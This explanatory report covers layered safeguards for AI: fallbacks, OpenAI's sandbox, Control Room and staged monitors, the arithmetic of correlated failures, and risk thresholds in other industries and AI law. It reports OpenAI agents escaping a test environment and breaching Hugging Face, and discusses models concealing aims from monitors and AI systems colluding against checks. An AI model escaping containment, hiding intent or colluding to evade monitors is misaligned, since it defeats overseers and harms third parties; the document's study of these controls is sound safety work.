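Adelard's report pairs every monitor with a recovery plan, because an alarm doesn't help if nothing can take over. The AI can hand control to a person or a simpler controller, or the system can come to a safe stop.

AI is usually chosen for jobs that conventional software can't fully do, so Adelard expects most handovers to go to a person, who needs enough time and practice to take control. A simpler, verified controller can take over when a reduced service is acceptable. For example, a warehouse robot might switch from its learned route to following a painted line at walking pace.

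The simpler controller also determines how early the monitor has to act. If it needs 20 metres to stop the robot, the monitor must switch control at least 20 metres before a wall, even if the AI could have stopped in 10. Some of the AI's extra skill then goes unused.

A safe stop is the simplest fallback, but it works only when doing nothing is harmless. A robot arm on a factory floor can stop safely, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a hospital can't stop supplying drugs that its patients urgently need.

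### OpenAI's layers at each stage

A post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes how one frontier developer combines such layers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, lists four of them. Alignment means getting the model itself to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing, together with other security measures, restricts the files, tools and networks that the model can reach. Blocking safeguards judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring finds abnormal behaviour so that people can investigate and intervene. OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves from research to release:

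| Stage | How people use the model | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' everyday work, outside the sandbox | Alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring |
| Public release | Use by individuals and organisations | Alignment, blocking safeguards and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. It changed its research systems after July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A sandbox now limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates it from the underlying computer, and a network barrier cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models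 try to break out.

A central system called the Control Room can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to write a stop function into each program. For frontier models, output also stops if the Control Room fails, so a fault in this layer interrupts research instead of removing the protection.

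Even a fast off switch has no effect until someone uses it. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

During internal use, the model can access the internet, employees' messages and OpenAI's source code. Before allowing this access, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect its misbehaviour. Employees who use OpenAI's coding agent must by default also use a reviewer program that sends risky-looking operations back to them. After public release, OpenAI also has to deal with people who want the model to do harm, so it adds outside testing for its most capable models and searches for patterns of misuse across accounts.

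Some of these layers can fail together. OpenAI explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. A model that had learned to conceal its aims would therefore defeat alignment and also weaken monitoring. The sandbox doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but OpenAI relies on it much less once employees start using the model. Blocking safeguards and network records would still offer some protection then.

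OpenAI evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. To quantify that judgement, it would need to know how often each layer fails and how often layers fail together.

### Multiplying the misses

Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 of the hospital's million drafts is dangerous, that the checking program misses 10% of these and that the pharmacist misses 20%. If the misses are independent, so that the pharmacist does no worse on drafts the program missed, the product rule applies:

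dangerous prescriptions reaching patients = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20 a year

The program alone would let through 100, and the pharmacist alone 200. Together, these two mediocre layers let through fewer than a single layer that misses 5% would.

But the program and the pharmacist may both struggle with the same drafts, such as those for a rare drug. The general form of the calculation replaces the pharmacist's overall miss rate with the rate for drafts that have already passed the program:

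P(both miss) = P(program misses) × P(pharmacist misses, given that the program missed)

If the pharmacist misses 60% of those drafts, 60 dangerous prescriptions reach patients each year, three times as many as before. The hospital could easily overlook the difference if it tested the pharmacist on all 1,000 dangerous drafts, including the 900 that the program caught. The pharmacist could miss 60 of the 100 drafts that the program missed and 140 of the other 900, and still have an overall miss rate of 20%. The hospital can conclude from the two separate rates only that between 0 and 100 dangerous prescriptions reach patients each year.

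The program and the pharmacist can miss the same prescriptions even without a shared fault. Suppose half the dangerous drafts are hard to spot and half are easy. The program misses 19% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones, which averages 10%, and the pharmacist misses 38% and 2%, which averages 20%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 36 in every 1,000 dangerous prescriptions get through, almost all of them hard cases. Attackers can make the overlap worse by discarding every attempt that fails the first check and working on getting the rest past the second.

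The hospital can estimate the conditional rate from its planted errors, but this gets harder as the first layer improves. If the program misses 10% of 1,000 planted errors, the hospital has about 100 cases on which to judge the pharmacist, but only one if the program misses 0.1%.

### Common causes

For redundant components of the same type, reliability engineers often use the beta factor, written β. It is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause which disables all of them. If each of two components fails with probability q, then

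P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. Suppose each of the hospital's two checking programs misses 10% of dangerous drafts, and 20% of those misses come from a drug table they both use. Then q is 0.1 and β is 0.2, and about 26 of the 1,000 dangerous drafts get past both programs. If the programs were fully independent, 10 would. With ten programs sharing the table, 20 would still get past them all, because every program would use the same wrong table. The hospital would gain more by correcting the table or giving one program a different source than by adding programs.

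Chemical engineers deal with shared causes differently, using layer of protection analysis, which they developed in the 1990s. The analyst considers one cause and one consequence at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each protective layer's probability of failing when needed. The analyst then compares the result with the frequency the company has decided to tolerate. If the result is higher, the plant needs another layer.

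A safeguard counts in the multiplication only if it is independent of the other layers and someone can test that it works. Suppose a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years. An operator responding to an alarm fails to prevent an explosion one time in 10, and an automatic shutdown and a relief valve each fail one time in 100. Multiplying all four numbers gives one explosion in a million years. But if the alarm and the shutdown read the same sensor, the analyst may count only one of them. Dropping the alarm gives one explosion in 100,000 years.

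The analysis treats each cause separately, so a layer can pass the independence test for one cause and fail it for another. The hospital's checking program fails the test when the cause is a wrong entry in a shared drug table, but may pass when the AI has misread the patient's weight.

The method is harder to apply to general-purpose AI because the analyst must start with a list of causes. Adelard points out that an AI component often has no clear definition of failure, and that its opacity undermines any claim to have found all the hazards. Even if the calculated risk is small, it covers only the causes on the list.

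### False alarms

Layers that catch rare harmful events also raise many alarms about harmless events. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The monitor raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 is true. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%.

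At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 800 hours. Adelard also warns that operators may start to ignore a sensor with many false positives, including its genuine alarms. If staff dismissed a third of the true alarms, the monitor's effective detection rate would fall from 90% to 60%.

OpenAI tries to solve this with stages that become more thorough and more expensive. First, probes look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result. An AI reviewer then reads the flagged agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describes a fourth stage, which compares the transcript with network records before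 deciding whether to alert a person. For frontier training runs and internal coding work, OpenAI skips the probes and starts with the AI reviewer.

The benefit is easy to calculate if every stage catches 90% of harmful actions, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. (These rates are invented, and each stage examines only what the previous one flagged.)

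| Number of stages | True alarms | False alarms | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 1 | 2.7 |

False alarms almost disappear, but misses nearly triple, because a harmful action escapes if any stage clears it. The hospital's arrangement has the opposite effect because either the program or the pharmacist can stop a draft alone. A dangerous draft must get past both, but the good drafts that each wrongly stops add up. A designer can't tell whether a third layer reduces or increases misses without specifying how the layers are connected.

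OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. This adds little protection against a rare event, since a single harmful action that the probes missed would have a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample. The sample is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss, which is its purpose according to Diario TI.

OpenAI tested the whole system by replaying the behaviour of the agents in the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to that incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch unfamiliar kinds of attack.

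### AI safety techniques that may fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider shared failures among techniques for making AI models safe in the first place. They compare a single technique that fails with probability 1 in 100 with ten that each fail with probability 1 in 10. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail together, that probability is 1 in 10, which is worse than using the single technique.

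They then examine seven techniques and ask which of seven conditions could defeat each:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the technique's expense or the loss of performance it causes.
- **Capability:** models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine the checks they perform on one another.
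- **Spreading misbehaviour:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- **Hard judging:** evaluating an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model carries over the wrong lesson from its safety training to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
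|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours those they prefer | Capability, deception, spreading misbehaviour, hard judging, bad generalisation |
| AI feedback | An AI rates outputs against written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, spreading misbehaviour, hard judging, bad generalisation |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Capability, deception, collusion, spreading misbehaviour, hard judging, bad generalisation |
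| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, spreading misbehaviour, hard judging, bad generalisation; cost is uncertain |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that match concepts such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions without pursuing goals | Cost, capability; collusion is uncertain |
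| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Cost, deception, collusion, bad generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to current models, but all three could fail under the same five conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries high risk. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate can expose a deceptive model that representation engineering might miss, and representation engineering still works under most of the conditions that make debate fail. In their technique-by-technique analysis, only bad generalisation threatens both. But when they wrote, nobody had shown debate working in a highly capable general model, and they regard its practical value as an open question.

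Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. They have no measured failure rates, and two techniques that share a failure condition may still fail in different cases when that condition arises. New experiments could also change some of their judgements. They leave out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additional layers because these work so differently. Their findings therefore apply mainly to alignment in OpenAI's scheme, and they don't imply that a sandbox would fail when alignment does.

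Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques whose failures overlap little with those of existing ones, even if the new techniques are somewhat less reliable. At the hospital, for example, a pharmacist who misses 30% of dangerous drafts, whether or not the program has caught them, lets 30 a year reach patients. The pharmacist who misses only 20% overall, but 60% of those the program missed, lets through 60.

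## How other hazardous industries decided what risk to accept

After calculating how often a plant's safety layers will all fail, an engineer needs to compare the result with a maximum acceptable frequency. Regulators and companies in other industries have set such limits for decades, and in one case the US Congress set the limit at zero.

### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause of 1958 forbids regulators to approve any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals recounted its origins in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The Food and Drug Administration had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney wanted the door to such approvals "slammed shut and locked". Scientists testified that nobody could determine a safe level for carcinogens, so Congress banned all carcinogenic additives.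 The ban dealt with the scientific uncertainty and took the decision away from an agency that Delaney thought had made it badly. People who want a zero-error requirement for AI can give the same two reasons.

The Delaney clause caused the most trouble with pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could permit a limited residue of a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops, and processed food could contain it up to the same concentration. But processing can concentrate a residue, as when grapes are dried into raisins. If the concentration rose above the raw-crop limit, the pesticide counted as an additive and the clause applied.

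Better science made the clause harder to accept. The EPA had approved benomyl on raisins and tomato products, and three other pesticides on other processed foods, before it had evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it listed all four as carcinogens. Chemists were also learning to measure smaller residues, and because the clause had no lower limit, better tests could add to the forbidden uses even where the danger was tiny. The EPA tried to create a lower limit by exempting negligible risks, which it generally defined as an added lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in a million, according to GAO, the congressional audit office.

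The Ninth Circuit rejected the exemption because the wording left the EPA no discretion. The agency had cited a National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that strict enforcement might ban some pesticides while allowing more dangerous ones that did not concentrate during processing. The court replied that only Congress could change the law. After the Supreme Court left the ruling in place in 1993, EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. Former EPA head William Reilly had warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones. The economist Osteen argues in *Pesticide Regulation Issues* that a standard which considers only one risk can increase others, because it prevents regulators from comparing a product with its alternatives.

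Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act in 1996 largely to solve this problem, according to *The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross, 1997). The act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead, which is still strict but lets the EPA judge how much residue is safe. The clause still governs other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration applied it to the dye Red No. 3 because the dye causes tumours in male rats, although the agency said that the way it causes them does not occur in humans.

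The Supreme Court had already considered what "safe" means in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest level it considered feasible. The court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that the agency first had to show a significant risk at the existing limit. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. The need for this evidence delayed the stricter limit until 1987, when the agency estimated the deaths it expected to prevent and set the limit at 1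 part per million again.

### A ceiling, a floor and ALARP between them

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, treats this as the same test as ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. Under its test, judges weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and an employer may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

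ALARP alone sets no upper limit, so a very dangerous activity could continue if making it safer cost enough. After an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, based on public opinion. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the resulting framework to other industries. It sets a ceiling of a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom a risk is imposed. The floor for both is 1 in a million per year. HSE rules out activities above the ceiling whatever their benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. Below the floor, it usually asks for nothing more unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. Risks in between are "tolerable" if they are ALARP. HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" because society puts up with a tolerable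 risk to get a benefit and expects someone to keep reducing it.

HSE says the ceilings "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often matters more than the average risk. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, a risk below the floor, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were avoiding cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants.

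A limit on each person's risk also doesn't determine how often an accident may kill many people at once. HSE therefore considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected there more than once in 5,000 years. Parliament had discussed the risk from the chemical and fuel plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE took its limit from that political decision. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, extends the limit by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Under that rule, an accident killing 500 people could happen at most once in 50,000 years, and one killing all eight billion people at most once in 800 billion years. No test or model could show that an accident was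 that rare, and HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid for risks very different from those of industrial plants. HSE also accepts that society may refuse a hazard whose consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. Yampolskiy's objection to accepting any risk of extinction is consistent with that principle.

### One ALARP decision

Suppose a safeguard at a chemical plant would cost £400,000 a year and prevent 0.1 deaths a year, or one death every ten years on average. The company compares its cost per death prevented with the most that the law would require it to spend:

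cost per death prevented = £400,000 ÷ 0.1 = £4 million

most the company must spend = value of preventing a death × disproportion factor = £2 million × 3 = £6 million

The company must install the safeguard because its £4 million cost is less than £6 million, which is three times the assumed £2 million value of preventing one death. That value applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people, such as 1,000 workers whose risk of death each falls by 1 in 1,000. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used about £1.65 million in 2008. Multiplying by 3 deliberately favours safety, because a cost then counts as "grossly" disproportionate only if it is more than three times the benefit.

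If this factor were below 2, the company could refuse the safeguard. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE assumes a minimum of 1 and mentions a suggested maximum of 10, with higher values for risks nearer the ceiling, but says it is unclear how the factor should rise. The decision depends just as much on the estimate of deaths prevented. If the safeguard prevents only 0.05 deaths a year, it costs £8 million per death prevented and the company need not install it. For a new technology, an estimate could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

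HSE expects companies to adopt established good practice before they make this calculation, whatever their own risk estimates. A machine that needs a guard must have one even if someone uses it for only a few minutes. The operator then has to list further measures and explain why it has not taken them. This makes ALARP less dependent on uncertain numbers, but an industry without established good practice lacks this starting point.

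ALARP can also become too strict. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report that the British government commissioned, describes it as a "ratchet" that sometimes forces risks down for negligible benefit. One example is a target that nuclear inspectors use for radiation received by people outside a site in normal operation. It starts with HSE's floor and assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises by 5% per sievert (a unit of radiation dose), even at very low doses:

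0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

A passenger on one transatlantic flight receives about four times the target dose of radiation, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year. Defenders say inspectors use the target only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. The Taskforce answers that companies and regulators treat it as a goal. The Taskforce also describes a reactor design whose makers added expensive air filters to cut the dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

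The calculation assumes that no safe threshold is known, which is also what scientists told Congress about carcinogens in 1958. But American regulators reached a different conclusion about radiation than Congress did about food additives. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* points out that US dose limits are above zero and reflect judgements about acceptable risk.

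The Taskforce wants to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. It cites a Supreme Court judgment in which Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute; *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) dates the judgment to 2011. In March 2026 the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) instead promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, while keeping HSE's framework and the legal dose limits. If a new test effectively reduced the factor from 3 to 1, the company in the example could leave out its safeguard, even though the danger and the cost would be the same.

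### Comparison with everyday risks

In 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals based on the risks that Americans already faced. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The risk that people living nearby die of cancer caused by the plant should also be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

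The commission used an accidental death rate of about 5 in 10,000 a year, which gives a limit of 5 in 10 million. For cancer, a rate of about 2 in 1,000 gives a limit of 2 in a million. These are goals for the regulator, and a plant doesn't automatically lose its licence by exceeding them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate.

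The comparison is easy to explain to the public, but people can face a risk without having accepted it. Many accidental deaths happen on roads that people have little choice about using. Psychologists have also found that people judge risks by more than the number of deaths. And a limit of 0.1% looks small only while few industries use it, because a thousand technologies that each added that much would double the risk of accidental death.

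The 1986 goals also cover only deaths, so a reactor accident that killed nobody but left a city uninhabitable could still meet both goals. An equivalent goal for AI would first need a list of the harms it covers. Some of those harms, such as a loss of political control, have no everyday death rate to use as a baseline.

### Failure rates and required risk reduction

Civil aviation sets limits for individual kinds of failure. Koessler and colleagues report that a failure that would prevent an American aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft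 had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them.

Even this limit allows some catastrophes. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight-hours. Over that time, a particular failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring. If all 100 failures were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine catastrophes on average, so manufacturers need most failures to be much rarer than the rule requires.

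Testing can't confirm such a low probability, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts. They also have to design the aircraft so that no single failure causes a catastrophe, even a failure they calculate to be very unlikely. Software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate as parts do, so certifiers instead ask for more rigorous development and checking when an error would be more dangerous. This makes errors less likely but does not measure how often they occur. The whole approach also depends on engineers judging each failure correctly, which they did not do with the Boeing 737 MAX.

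Process plants more often begin with the danger of the unprotected plant and calculate how much a safety system must reduce it. The international standard IEC 61508 divides the answer into four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, they are:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
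|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In the reactor from the previous section, the cooling fails once in ten years and the relief valve fails one time in 100. With the valve alone, the reactor would explode once in 1,000 years. If the company tolerates one explosion in 200,000 years, the automatic shutdown has to reduce the risk by a factor of 200, so it must meet level 2.

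A level describes one safety function and doesn't show whether the company chose a good target. If the cooling actually fails every year, the same shutdown allows one explosion in 20,000 years. The levels are also weaker evidence for software than for hardware. Engineers can count how often valves stick, but for software the standard mainly prescribes development methods, and stricter ones at higher levels.

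### Weighing benefit against risk

Medical devices can't all be held to the same risk limit, because a risk that would be unacceptable in a sticking plaster may be worth taking with an artificial heart. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, therefore sets no numerical limit. The manufacturer writes down its own criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies hazards, estimates their risks and reduces them, starting with the design. When a remaining risk fails the criteria and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may still proceed if the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer must also evaluate all the remaining risks together and keep collecting information once the device is in use.

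For example, an implant might prevent 30 strokes and cause 5 serious infections per 1,000 patients. The manufacturer could defend the implant if a stroke is generally worse than an infection, but would have a much weaker case if a drug prevented the same strokes without surgery. If the manufacturer later sold the implant to people with a lower risk of stroke, the implant might prevent only 3 strokes per 1,000 patients while still causing 5 serious infections.

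The weakness is that a manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and profits if its device meets them. Device regulators can limit this by examining the evidence and refusing approval. Patients also usually receive both the benefit and the risk, and a doctor can ask them whether they accept that risk. If an AI model helps its users write software but also makes cyberattacks on strangers easier, no one can ask those strangers in the same way. Adding up the benefits and harms would hide that they fall on different people.

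### What AI often lacks

All these methods need an estimate of how often things go wrong. Nuclear engineers had seen few reactor accidents, but they could estimate the probability of one from long records of failed pumps and valves. Nobody has such records for the parts of a language model, although operators of driverless cars can count crashes and miles. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of risk from frontier AI highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warn that a risk threshold may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates.

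Designs in these industries also change slowly. An airliner may fly for decades in much the same form, and a relief valve has one function. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that frontier AI changes so quickly that it lacks a stable scientific consensus. It adds that most risk-management standards for AI predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A hospital AI program with one fixed task and version is much closer to a medical device, so its makers can borrow more from these industries.

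Regulators in the older industries can also forbid an activity. Britain's nuclear regulator can shut down a plant that exceeds its limits. HSE describes how Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because no one could confidently control exposure to it and industry had alternatives. A system based on acceptable risk can therefore include outright bans. In frontier AI, by contrast, Koessler and colleagues found that companies made the main decisions about training and release without clear limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. A regulator would still need the legal power to stop a release and enough expertise to challenge a company's risk estimates.

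## Where AI laws and AI companies draw the line

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets regulators take dangerous AI systems off the market, but it sets no numerical limit on risk. American guidance and state laws also do not say how likely a disaster is allowed to be. Companies therefore mostly decide what risk is acceptable, and how closely anyone checks their compliance varies from one set of rules to another.

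### From "free of errors" to "acceptable"

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, came close to requiring error-free data. Article 10 required the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or form part of a medical device. No hospital could have met that requirement with a million real patient records, because clerks mistype weights and doctors revise diagnoses. The final text requires the data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. The company that puts a system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, can now defend an imperfect dataset by showing how it looked for errors and corrected them.

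The Act still has outright bans, but they apply to uses of AI rather than to errors. For example, Article 5 bans certain kinds of social scoring, however accurate the scores are.

For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires measures that reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must take these measures in much the same order as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, starting with design changes as far as technically feasible. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance, and such thresholds make sense only if some failures are permissible.

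Two other articles require particular layers, though neither specifies an error rate. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and as much resilience to errors and faults as possible, and lists backups as one way to achieve that resilience.

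Although the phrase "is judged" does not specify who judges, the provider assesses its own system for most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems, as well as products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside approval. Authorities can investigate later, and under Article 82 they can order changes even to a system that meets every requirement if they find that it still presents a risk. The provider's judgement is therefore provisional, but an authority may not examine it until something has gone wrong.

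In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino considered the draft's requirement that providers reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable if read narrowly. A hospital could always add another pharmacist to check prescriptions, so on a literal reading it could never stop adding them. They preferred amendments by the European Parliament that introduced reasonableness. As in negligence law, a provider would weigh the probability and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it. They also wanted detailed guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected, because deciding what is acceptable involves values as well as engineering.

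The final Act limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or information, but it doesn't specify whether cost alone can make a measure unreasonable. British law does, by testing whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

A harmonised standard could make the duty more definite, because authorities presume that a provider who follows one complies with the articles it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for the high-risk AI standards. Their risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still a draft in November 2025, when the Commission proposed delaying the duties, partly because the standards were late. The amending law took effect in July 2026 and moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for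 AI in regulated products. No provider has yet had to defend its judgment of acceptable risk under Article 9.

### American guidance and state law

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, warns in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because organisations cannot prevent every failure and may waste scarce resources trying. NIST leaves the amount of risk to tolerate up to each organisation and any laws that apply to it. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the framework even if one permitted ten times as many harmful prescriptions as the other. Koessler and colleagues note that NIST also gives little guidance on how to define a tolerance. However, NIST does advise organisations to stop developing and using a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can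 manage those risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to setting a numerical limit on risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards, and follow it. The law does not set a level of risk above which they are forbidden to release a model.

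New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have banned releasing a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments modelled on California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked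 only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that this would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

The figures match California's definition, where they determine when a possible incident counts as catastrophic. Ordinary liability would still apply to smaller harms, so the figures don't give a company permission to kill 49 people. But the critics have a point about the government's power to act in advance, because under the draft bill it could not block a model that threatened to kill 40. The bill and the California law also specify how severe a harm must be but not how likely. "Threatened" and "material" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a million. HSE, the British safety regulator, combines its figure of 50 deaths with a frequency of at most once in 5,000 years.

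### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Companies have mostly used capability thresholds, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, instead of risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. This lets them avoid stating a probability. Koessler and colleagues describe a third type, compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination.

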